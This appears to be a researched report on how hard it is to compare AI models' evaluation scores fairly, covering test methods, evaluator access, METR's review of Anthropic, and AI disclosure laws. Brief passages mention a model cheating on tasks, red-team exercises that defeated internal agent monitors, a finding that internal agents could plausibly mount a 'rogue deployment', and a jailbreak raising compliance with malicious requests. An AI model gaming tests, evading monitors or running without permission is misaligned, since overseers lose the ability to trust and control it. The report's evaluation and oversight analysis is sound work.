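A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read what is inside. It can hide both the model and the test:

1. The developer and evaluator agree on a program that loads the model, asks the questions, marks the answers and releases only the total score.
2. They load the program into an enclave, and the processor signs a statement identifying exactly what is running. Each side checks that this is the program they agreed on.
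3. The developer sends the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
4. The program runs the test, releases the score and deletes everything else.

The extra computation is small. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found in 2024 that the protected mode of Nvidia's Hopper processors slowed most language-model queries by less than 7%. Adapting the developer's software and persuading its security team to allow the test are probably larger obstacles.

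An enclave would keep the questions secret and prevent the developer from adding hidden filters or sending questions to another model. But it wouldn't show whether the model had been trained on similar tasks, or whether the agreed prompt suited it. If the program releases only a total score, the evaluator can't tell whether a wrong answer came from a real mistake or a badly formatted reply. Both sides also have to trust the company that made the processor. In the one trial that Bucknall and colleagues discuss, the method supported only benchmark tests, and the evaluator had to learn the model's architecture.

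A neutral organisation could hold both the model and the test, which would avoid most of the technical work. But developers would have to give up some control, and someone would have to make sure the organisation was neutral.

### Publishing results question by question

These arrangements don't help someone who has only the published scores. She could learn much more if evaluators released the result for each question. Suppose Model A answers 400 of 500 questions correctly and Model B answers 380. Calculated from the totals alone, the standard error of the 4-point difference is about 2.6 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The individual results might show that both models were right or both were wrong on 460 questions, only A was right on 30, and only B was right on 10. The standard error would then be about 1.3 points, and A's lead would be unlikely to be due to chance.

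*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes making it the norm to release evaluation data for each question in a standard format. The same research team built OpenEval, a public collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions. Each record includes the question, the exact input, the model's settings and response, and the score.

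One study calculated the difficulty and discrimination of 567 questions from MMLU and 1,000 from its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Difficulty is based on models' average score on the question. Discrimination is the correlation between a model's score on the question and its total on all the others. If discrimination is negative, the models that do best on the rest of the test tend to fail the question, which may mean that the answer key is wrong or the wording is ambiguous. MMLU-Pro had a smaller proportion of weak questions than MMLU, but some remained even though experts had reviewed it. Many of its questions had also become very easy for models released after June 2024.

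Individual results can also show that a test measures the wrong thing. A task in bAbI, an older set of reasoning tests, gives the model facts such as "wolves are afraid of mice" and "Emily is a wolf", and asks what Emily is afraid of. Researchers grouped questions that the same models tended to get right or wrong. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. The groups shouldn't depend on the answer if the task measures deduction, so part of the difference between models came from which animals they tended to name. Two developers' models could therefore score differently on this task even if they were equally good at deduction.

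Releasing the questions makes contamination easier, but the researchers reply that developers need to know the questions to remove them from training data, and that evaluators can delay the release or restrict access. Evaluators could also publish a table showing which answers were right and wrong, with code numbers in place of the questions. This would be enough to compare two models precisely and find suspicious questions, but not to discover why they were suspicious. The bAbI problem, for example, became clear only when the researchers looked at the answers.

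Researchers can use question-level data to reduce the effect of chance and faulty questions on a comparison, but they can't correct for differences in reasoning budget or harness unless the evaluator recorded those settings.

### What each question demands

Scores from different tests are hard to compare, because two tests of "reasoning" may require different abilities. Microsoft's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance* describes ADeLe, a method that tries to measure what each question requires. An AI model follows detailed rubrics to rate each question from 0 to 5 on 18 scales. The scales cover abilities such as attention and reasoning, knowledge of various subjects, and features such as how common the task is on the internet. The evaluator then runs the model she is testing on many rated questions. For each scale, she plots the tested model's success rate against the rating and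 records the level at which it succeeds half the time. These 18 levels make up the model's ability profile, which she can compare with the ratings of a new task.

In a study published in *Nature* on 1 April 2026, researchers rated 16,000 examples from 20 benchmarks and profiled 15 models. The ratings showed that a benchmark based on civil service examinations, meant to test logic, also required specialised knowledge. Another benchmark, TimeQA, contained only questions of medium difficulty, so it couldn't separate two very strong models or two very weak ones. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), the study also found that researchers who disagree about whether AI can reason are often using tests that demand different levels of reasoning.

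Microsoft reports that a system based on the ratings predicted with about 88% accuracy whether models such as GPT-4o would succeed on a task, outperforming traditional methods. Whether 88% is impressive depends on how often the models succeed. If a model succeeds on 80% of tasks, always predicting success will be right 80% of the time.

ADeLe is the best answer so far to the argument that predicting a model's behaviour requires disclosure, because it makes useful predictions from outputs alone. But it accounts for training data only by rating how common a task is online, and that rating is the same for every model. If a developer has trained its model on 600,000 private examples of a rare task, ADeLe will still rate the task as rare and may overestimate the model's general ability.

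### Separating ability from size

Large models tend to do better than small ones on almost every test. A statistical analysis that looks for a general ability behind many scores may therefore find little more than the number of parameters. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to separate the two with this equation:

B = L[w log n] + E

B is a table of scores, with a row for each test and a column for each model, and n lists the models' sizes in parameters. The weights w show how strongly each underlying ability grows with the logarithm of size, and L shows how much each test draws on each ability. E is the remainder, such as the effect of odd instructions in one test. Before fitting the equation, Kearns converted each score to a form of log odds based on log[(B − c)/(1 − B)], where c is the score a model would get by guessing.

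The data came from 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning and language puzzles. To test the method, Kearns left out each task in turn, estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, and used the lowest 80% of scores on the missing task to predict the highest 20%. The average squared error was 3.56 with size alone, 1.47 with an existing method that summarises scores without allowing for measurement error, and 1.16 with Kearns's method. Kearns's method beat the existing one on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference between the two was far from statistically significant (p = 0.64).

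Kearns's explanation for the improvement also needs some qualification. In a standard analysis of the raw scores, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests shared and seemed to be mostly a proxy for size. In Kearns's model, the largest three factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%, and corresponded roughly to simple tasks, tasks needing some reasoning or intuition, and tasks with many steps. However, an analysis of the converted scores without information about size gave nearly the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%). So the conversion to log odds, rather than the information about size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor.

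The method can show that two models with similar averages have different strengths, and it allows for quirks in individual tests. It can't identify contamination that raises a model's scores on many tests at once, since those higher scores look just like greater ability. It also requires parameter counts, which the developers of most leading closed models keep private.

### What published results leave out

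Most published scores lack even the basic information that these methods need. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common format for evaluation results and collected more than 200,000 of them, covering 22,235 models. In 98% of the entries, the service that ran the model was missing or marked as unknown. When each of 31 source formats is given equal weight, so that the largest sources don't dominate, an average of 27% of entries name the service. The average is 23% for the temperature (which controls how random the answers are) and also 23% for the maximum answer length.

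Even detailed records can hide problems. Batzner and colleagues reran three open models on 14 tests from the HELM framework and compared the results question by question. On one test, the official records for a Pythia model contained empty answers, each marked as zero, but in the rerun the model produced answers, and some were right. On another, the rerun used different questions from the original despite following the same instructions, so the two scores weren't comparable.

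*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 results in the same format. It checked whether they included the temperature and maximum answer length and, for agent tests, also the harness, the plan and the limits on the run. At least one of these was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The plan and limits were missing for all agent tests. In the 180 cases where a developer and an outside evaluator both reported results for the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outside evaluators' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

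These figures may exaggerate what developers withhold, because much of the data came from leaderboards and automatic converters, which can miss a setting that a developer described elsewhere. But a reader comparing leaderboard scores faces the same gaps. The two studies also aren't independent, since Reuel and colleagues took their results from *Every Eval Ever*.

Someone comparing models usually can't check one source against another. In one study, 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences will be due to chance, because the threshold doesn't account for sampling error.

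### Reporting a range of scores

An evaluator who doesn't know a test condition can report how the score would vary across the plausible conditions. Batzner and colleagues give the example of Meta's LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 on MMLU with one harness and 48.8 with another. If a rival model scored 55 with an unknown harness, a reader couldn't tell which model is better. If the rival scored 70, it is probably better, though its harness may have raised its score.

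To produce such a range, the evaluator names the unknown condition, chooses plausible limits for it and recalculates each score at those limits. Suppose that A scores 82 and B scores 74 on a public programming test. She thinks that either model may have seen up to 15% of the questions and would get 95% of those right, which she can correct for with the exposure formula. She also thinks that an unfamiliar harness may have moved either score by up to 4 points in either direction. (The numbers are invented, but 4 points is modest compared with the harness effects that Epoch AI measured.)

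| Unknown condition | A's score | B's score | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 74 | 8 |
| Exposure of 0–15% | 79.7 to 82 | 70.3 to 74 | 5.7 to 11.7 |
| Harness effect of −4 to +4 | 78 to 86 | 70 to 78 | 0 to 16 |
| Both | 75.7 to 86 | 66.3 to 78 | −2.3 to 19.7 |

Overlapping score ranges don't always leave the ranking in doubt, so she should calculate the range of the lead directly. If both developers used the same harness and it affected both models equally, A's lead would still be 8 points, even though each score could be anywhere in an 8-point range. Sampling error adds to these ranges, and with 500 questions the standard error of the lead is about 2.6 points.

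These ranges aren't confidence intervals. They don't show how likely each value is, and the most extreme leads require every unknown to favour the same model. The ranges also depend on the limits the evaluator chose, so she should explain her choice and publish the formula to let readers try other values. Otherwise, a developer that dislikes its score could choose limits wide enough to make any ranking look uncertain.

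The table also shows that, for this comparison, the evaluator would learn more from rerunning the test than from searching the training data. If both developers proved that their models had seen none of the questions, A's lead could still be anywhere from 0 to 16 points. If she instead ran both models in one harness that suited them equally well, A would lead by at least 5.7 points for any amount of exposure within her limits.

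## What third-party evaluators are allowed to see

Outsiders have to guess how many test questions a model saw in training, or how much a filter lowered its score. Third-party evaluators given access by the developer can sometimes measure these things. How much they can measure depends on what the developer agrees to show them, which has varied widely between developers.

### Three levels of access

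*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common way to describe the access that developers give third-party evaluators. It separates three things a developer can grant: access to the model, information about it, and time. The paper is about tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, but the same access affects how well an evaluator can compare models on anything else.

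With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the outputs. The developer may also show them the model's raw reasoning, let them switch off the filters, or give them a "helpful-only" version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities of output tokens, and lets evaluators fine-tune the model on their own data. With white-box access, evaluators can inspect the whole model, including its activations (the numbers it computes as it runs), and fine-tune it in any way.

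Charnock and colleagues define three access levels, each combining a depth of model access with an amount of information. They believe the levels correspond to three standards in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access without defining the term.

| Level | Model access | Information | When it might be suitable |
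|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

At AL1, an evaluator can measure the effect of safeguards if the developer also provides a version with the filters off and a helpful-only version. She runs the same questions on these and on the filtered model, then compares the results to see how many points the filters and the model's own refusals take off the score. With Claude Fable 5, this could have produced a science score for the model itself, which neither published score provided. The minimal information also covers the system prompt and the model's tools and permissions, so she can check whether these were the same for two rival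 models. She learns which subjects the developer covered in fine-tuning but not how much material it used, so she may suspect that a model was trained on test tasks but can't measure how much.

With AL2, the evaluator could correct for that training by fine-tuning two closed models on the same 100,000 practice questions before testing them, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did with open models. She could also score answers by the probabilities the models assign to them and find out which sampling settings the developer uses.

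Evaluators can score a model more precisely if they can see its token probabilities. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each of 500 questions correctly. Asking each question once adds a random error of about 2.2 points to the score, and reading the probability of the right answer instead removes this error. This works best for short answers. If the model reasons first, the probability of its answer depends on the reasoning, which varies between runs, so evaluators would still need repeated runs.

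Only AL3 lets evaluators check directly for contamination. It gives them details of what the training data contains and how it was collected and filtered, and lets them run controlled queries on the datasets. They could search for the test questions and estimate what share the model saw during training. They would also see how the developer built its agent harness and read the full reports of its internal tests, so they could find out whether a published score came from unusual conditions.

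These levels suit safety testing better than general comparisons. The additional training-data information at AL2 covers only dual-use material, which has both peaceful and harmful uses, so it would hardly help someone comparing two models at mathematics. The lists also omit reinforcement-learning environments, and information about those might have helped METR explain why GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often.

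An evaluator's time with a model also limits the performance she can get from it. The EU code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In a week, an evaluator can run existing tests and try some basic prompts, but she has little time to build a harness suited to the model or repeat failed runs. If she has a week with one developer's model and a month with another's, the second may score higher because she had longer to learn how to use it. But the developer may change the model during a long evaluation, so the version she tested may differ from the one it releases.

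Developers have some good reasons for limiting access. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and an evaluator who works with several companies may carry ideas from one to another. Attackers may also target the evaluator. METR's *Updates* describes two incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole METR's key to some public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, or by having evaluators work on site as auditors do in other industries.

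### METR inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 doesn't fit neatly into any of the three levels. Most of what METR saw was information about how Anthropic makes its models, or outside-the-box access, and it saw far more of this than evaluators usually do. METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and whether AI systems were responsible. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces METR's summary of the data on his blog, thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It includes:

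- benchmark scores for Anthropic's internal models, with sample tasks and answers
- the history of improvements in pretraining, reinforcement learning and the efficient use of data and hardware
- training compute in many domains
- staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents
- internal surveys and analyses, and about 15 interviews with key staff

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were highly uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

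The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to the news site Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method matters at least as much as the statistical error.

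Part of the acceleration shows up only in unreleased models that nobody outside can test, so even an evaluator with full access to every public model would miss it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had given an acceleration of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes data from newer, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

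Anthropic's index concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to verify, so METR may have overestimated progress on work that is harder to check. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison. But METR notes that the index has sometimes understated the growth in real-world impact, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

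When METR included other developers' models in the analysis, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. If the second explanation is right, this is another case of unequal practice, and an Anthropic model is better than a rival with the same index score. Eleven weeks inside Anthropic couldn't settle which explanation is right, because that depends on how the other companies trained their models.

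METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed that this was very uncertain. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

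### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the public version, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Mowshowitz particularly regrets losing METR's analysis of bottlenecks, which would have helped readers judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

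Readers can't weigh the missing evidence themselves or compare it with evidence from elsewhere, so they have to trust METR's judgement far more than METR thinks ideal for such an important question. Much of that evidence has several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic are unsure how it fits together. Members of the METR team also disagreed on some points, so another competent evaluator with the same evidence might have given a different figure.

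Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what is driving the speedup are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right choice, though it was still considering the pros and cons.

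This is a good argument for keeping training methods secret, but it is less convincing for figures that show only the size of the acceleration. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the redactions also limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Anthropic was preparing to go public that month, so it had commercial as well as safety reasons for secrecy. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason contributed to a particular redaction.

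An evaluator can still tell the public something useful about evidence it can't publish. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

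METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. A reader of the public version could not have known that the estimate was so close to the threshold.

### Minimum conditions for embedded evaluators

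In September 2026, several heads of AI companies called for embedded evaluators, outside evaluators who work inside a developer for a period with access to its systems and staff. More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, responded with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its five conditions can be used to judge METR's arrangement with Anthropic.

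| Condition in the letter | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent, keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings | METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. METR drew its own conclusions, but Anthropic could redact the report |
| Developers embed several organisations with different expertise | METR worked alone, but disclosed that its team was divided |
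| Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, with redactions only to protect critical interests | METR described its access and the redactions, but the public can't see most of the key evidence |
| Evaluators are safe from retaliation and from losing their funding | METR relies on donations and had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August |
| Evaluators have the same access as highly privileged employees | METR got most of what it requested, but Anthropic withheld a few items and excluded some sensitive topics from interviews |

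The arrangement didn't break any promise to meet these conditions. METR started work before the letter existed, and McCandlish says the project is separate from Anthropic's commitment to embed evaluators. The arrangement still shows a weakness in the condition on publication. The letter allows redactions that protect critical interests in intellectual property, security or public safety, and Anthropic's defence relies on much the same interests. Because the letter doesn't specify who decides whether an interest is critical, a developer could remove most of the important evidence and claim to have met the condition.

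On 16 November, OpenAI announced its own agreements with four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour; Transluce, a nonprofit that develops tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Critics said the agreements fell short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge in September to match Anthropic's commitment.

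The letter asks for evaluators with differing expertise, and OpenAI's use of four groups comes closer to that than METR's solo assessment of Anthropic did. Three of Transluce's leaders and a member of METR's policy staff had signed the letter in a personal capacity, so OpenAI chose at least some evaluators whose staff support stricter terms. But the number of evaluators matters less for comparing developers than what the evaluators can see and publish. If OpenAI shows an evaluator its training data and Anthropic shows one its compute records, the public will know more about both companies but still have no matching information to compare.

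### Detailed knowledge without a common measure

METR's estimate for Anthropic compares the company with its own past, so a similar estimate for OpenAI would not show which company has the better models or is improving faster. In an invented example, one developer's models used to gain 8 points a year on some index and now gain 16, while another's used to gain 15 and now gain 21. The first developer's rate has doubled and the second's has increased by a factor of only 1.4, but the second is still improving faster. If each developer used its own index, we could not tell which was improving faster.

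Results from the same evaluator can still be hard to compare across companies. In March 2026, METR published the results of an exercise in which one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents. In October, it published a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR reports "several novel vulnerabilities" at Anthropic and "a number of novel vulnerabilities" at OpenAI. Readers can't tell from these descriptions which company's monitoring is safer, because two people may find more than one, the Anthropic exercise covered only some of its systems, and the reports were published seven months apart. Even with exact counts, one serious vulnerability could matter more than ten minor ones.

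METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the best evidence that developers can accept common terms. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information such as how each company used them. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) summarises a joint conclusion that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. None of the companies had the right to approve the report.

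Deep access can therefore sometimes come on compatible terms. However, the terms of this pilot project were better suited to drawing a conclusion about the industry than to ranking its members. Each company could redact or anonymise its private information, and could withdraw without any public notice until it had approved the use of that information. If the companies with the worst results are the most likely to withdraw, the remaining ones will look better than the industry as a whole. Private testing on Arena causes a similar problem.

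Some of the terms have improved since then. In the pilot, METR explicitly mentioned redactions only when it considered them important enough, but in its later work at Anthropic it had a right to disclose them. The signatories of the evaluators' letter also point to METR's pilot report as an early use of AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Developers and evaluators who adopt the standard would share rules on independence, access and transparency, but would still have to agree on which test to run.

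A common measurement would require less access than METR had at Anthropic. Each developer could provide its strongest internal model with the filters off, and one evaluator could test all the models on the same tasks, with equal effort and for the same number of weeks. The developers would not have to reveal training data or research plans, but they would have to let the evaluator publish the scores under their names. A company may find that harder to accept than a long confidential review, because it can redact a sensitive passage from a report, but removing its score from a ranking would make the ranking almost useless.

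Even these scores would have hidden constraints. One developer might have trained its model on thousands of similar tasks, and the evaluator would need AL2 access to correct for that training or AL3 access to search for contamination. But she could rule out filters, budgets and differences in elicitation time as explanations for a gap in scores.

### Closed models, open weights and government tests

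Evaluators also get different access to closed and open-weight models. METR's *Featured Research* labels its evaluations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models "Partnership", and its three reports on the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen "No company involvement". An evaluator who downloads an open-weight model effectively has white-box access: she can fine-tune it, read all its output probabilities and take as long as she likes, and the developer can't redact her report. But she usually knows little about its training data and has no one to ask how best to run it. With a closed model, she may have the developer's advice and some internal information but be unable to fine-tune the model or see inside it.

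These differences can bias a comparison in either direction. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it a guide to setting up its harness. If METR had then compared Sol with an open-weight model that had no such guide, some of any lead Sol showed could have come from better elicitation. If METR had fine-tuned the open-weight model for the test, that model would have had the advantage.

Governments face the same problem when they compare rival models. In December 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the AI Security Institute (AISI), published the results of a joint test of OpenAI's o1. They tested o1 before its release and compared it with earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The American institute found that o1 solved 45% of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, while the best of the earlier models solved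 35%.

That is a difference of only four challenges. If the two results came from independent samples, the standard error of the gap would be about 11 points, which is larger than the gap. The standard error is probably smaller because both models attempted the same challenges, but we can't tell how much smaller from the two percentages alone. The challenges were also public, so either model might have seen some of the solutions in training. The institutes could therefore say roughly where o1 stood among models at the time, but they could not establish from this test that OpenAI had overtaken Anthropic.

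CAISI made a much broader comparison in September 2025, testing three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It ran DeepSeek's open weights on its own servers but could use closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 only through their developers' services. The widest performance gaps were in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Some of the benchmarks were private, so contamination is a less likely explanation for the gaps on those tests. But private benchmarks can't rule out that the American developers had trained their models on more tasks of the same type.

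CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. With it, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. A developer that serves a closed model can add filters around it, but a downloaded copy of DeepSeek has only the refusals it learned in training. The figures are therefore good evidence of what an attacker could get from each system, but weaker evidence of which developer better trained its model to refuse. Comparing DeepSeek only with gpt-oss, an American reference model that was also open-weight, would come closer to showing the difference in training. All of these models now have successors, so the figures are of little use for comparing the same developers today.

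Governments don't necessarily get more time than private evaluators. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a government compared its results from such a short test with those from a longer test of a rival model, the differences would reflect its own preparation as well as the models.

### Whether developers act on what evaluators find

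Anthropic has given METR more access with each review. METR says that for a review it published in October 2025, Anthropic provided an unredacted risk report, its staff's internal review and interviews with key employees. For the February 2026 risk report, Anthropic also answered more than two dozen written questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. By the autumn it was sharing benchmark scores for unreleased models and detailed data on training compute.

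It is less clear that the content of Anthropic's reports has changed. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR particularly criticised a staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and thought it provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic later gave METR much better data on the same subject. The criticism may not have caused this, because McCandlish says the two organisations began the work earlier in the year in anticipation of faster progress. In August, Anthropic's public report still expressed more confidence than its private one that the acceleration was below a factor of 2.

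McCandlish promised a further report on the speed of progress within Anthropic and new steps on safety and security. These would be better evidence of a response, especially if Anthropic says which METR findings led to which changes. There is a precedent from October 2025, when METR published its recommendations on how OpenAI had tested the risks of its gpt-oss models, together with OpenAI's follow-up. A record like that lets readers see what the developer did about each recommendation, even if they can't see all of the evidence behind it.

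## Disclosure rules, common standards and capability thresholds

METR had inside access to Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it, and a developer can refuse such access. A law can require every developer to disclose the same information. It can also impose duties based on a model's capabilities, such as extra security for models above a capability threshold, and the regulator then needs scores that are comparable across developers.

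Suppose a duty applies to any model that scores at least 50% on a test of hacking skills. The regulator runs two models in a common harness, and each developer also runs its model in a harness of its own. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Common harness | Developer's own harness |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 46% | 58% |
| Model B | 52% | 54% |
| Models the duty covers | B only | A and B |

Only B exceeds the threshold in the common harness, but both models exceed it in their developers' own harnesses, where A scores higher. If customers can run A in the harness where it scores 58%, criminals can too, and a regulator using the common harness has imposed the duty on the less capable model and exempted the more capable one.

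Letting each developer choose its harness wouldn't help. Developers usually want high scores, but under this rule A's developer would want a low one and could truthfully report 46%. A regulator worried about misuse should use each model's higher score, after checking that the harness doesn't contain the answers.

Underestimating a model's ability also has different consequences from overestimating it. A poor harness or a small reasoning budget lowers scores, so the duty isn't applied to a dangerous model. Contamination raises scores, so a harmless model gets security it doesn't need. Near the threshold, chance alone causes both kinds of mistake. On a test of 500 questions, a model that would average 48% scores 50% or more about one time in five.

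### The thresholds in current laws

California, New York and Illinois avoided this problem by leaving scores out of their laws. All three apply to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A developer can estimate its compute before it starts training, and the choice of harness doesn't affect the number. But outsiders can rarely check that number, since few developers disclose their training compute.

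Compute is also an imperfect guide to ability. Anthropic has some of the strongest models, yet Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The California and Illinois laws count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run. If Kaplan's figures count them too, most of those models fall outside the legal definition of a frontier model. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to change the definition, and it must also consider whether anyone besides the developer can verify that a model is covered.

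The European Union's AI Act comes closer to a capability threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but the underlying test is whether the model has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. To apply that definition, the European Commission has to compare different developers' models, and the Act doesn't specify which evaluation harness to use.

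The American states let companies set their own capability thresholds. Each large developer must publish a framework describing the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Two companies could both comply even if one set its threshold at 50% on one test and the other set its threshold at 70% on a different test.

### What developers have to reveal

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation on each model's architecture, number of parameters, training compute, testing, and training data, including where the data came from and how they selected it. An evaluator could answer many questions with this documentation, but developers only have to give it to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, and only on request. Companies that build products on the model get a shorter version.

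The public gets a summary of the training content. In the Commission's template, developers name large public datasets and list the top 10% of websites by the amount of text collected from them. They report the total amount of text by ticking one of three boxes, the middle of which covers a billion to 10 trillion tokens. An outsider may learn that a developer collected text from a code-sharing site, but not whether that text included the answers to a programming benchmark.

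The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but signing it can help developers show that they comply with the AI Act. It covers test conditions in the most detail. Signatories with the most capable models agree to elicit their models' abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could, and to keep test questions out of training. They also send the AI Office a report on each model with their methods, results and a few random samples of its outputs. When the code came out in 2025, Meta declined to sign it and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so even the AI Office doesn't get matching reports from every developer.

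California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. In *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), DLA Piper expected it to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text. With each new frontier model, a developer must publish a report that includes the developer's website and a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement.

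In the law's opening findings, the legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The reports are mandatory, but the law specifies no common test, harness or reasoning budget, and its list of required disclosures doesn't include architecture or training data. A separate California law requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about the data they used for training, according to Plural's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*.

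Two other California bills from 2025 deal with those who check AI developers. SB 813, as introduced, would have the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and would give certified developers some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state. Neither bill would directly give outsiders information about a model, but common rules for certifiers and auditors could make later disclosures more reliable.

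The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect in January 2027. According to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*, the act requires a transparency report with almost the same contents as California's. The main difference for comparing models may come later, because New York might be able to standardise the reports without passing another law. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

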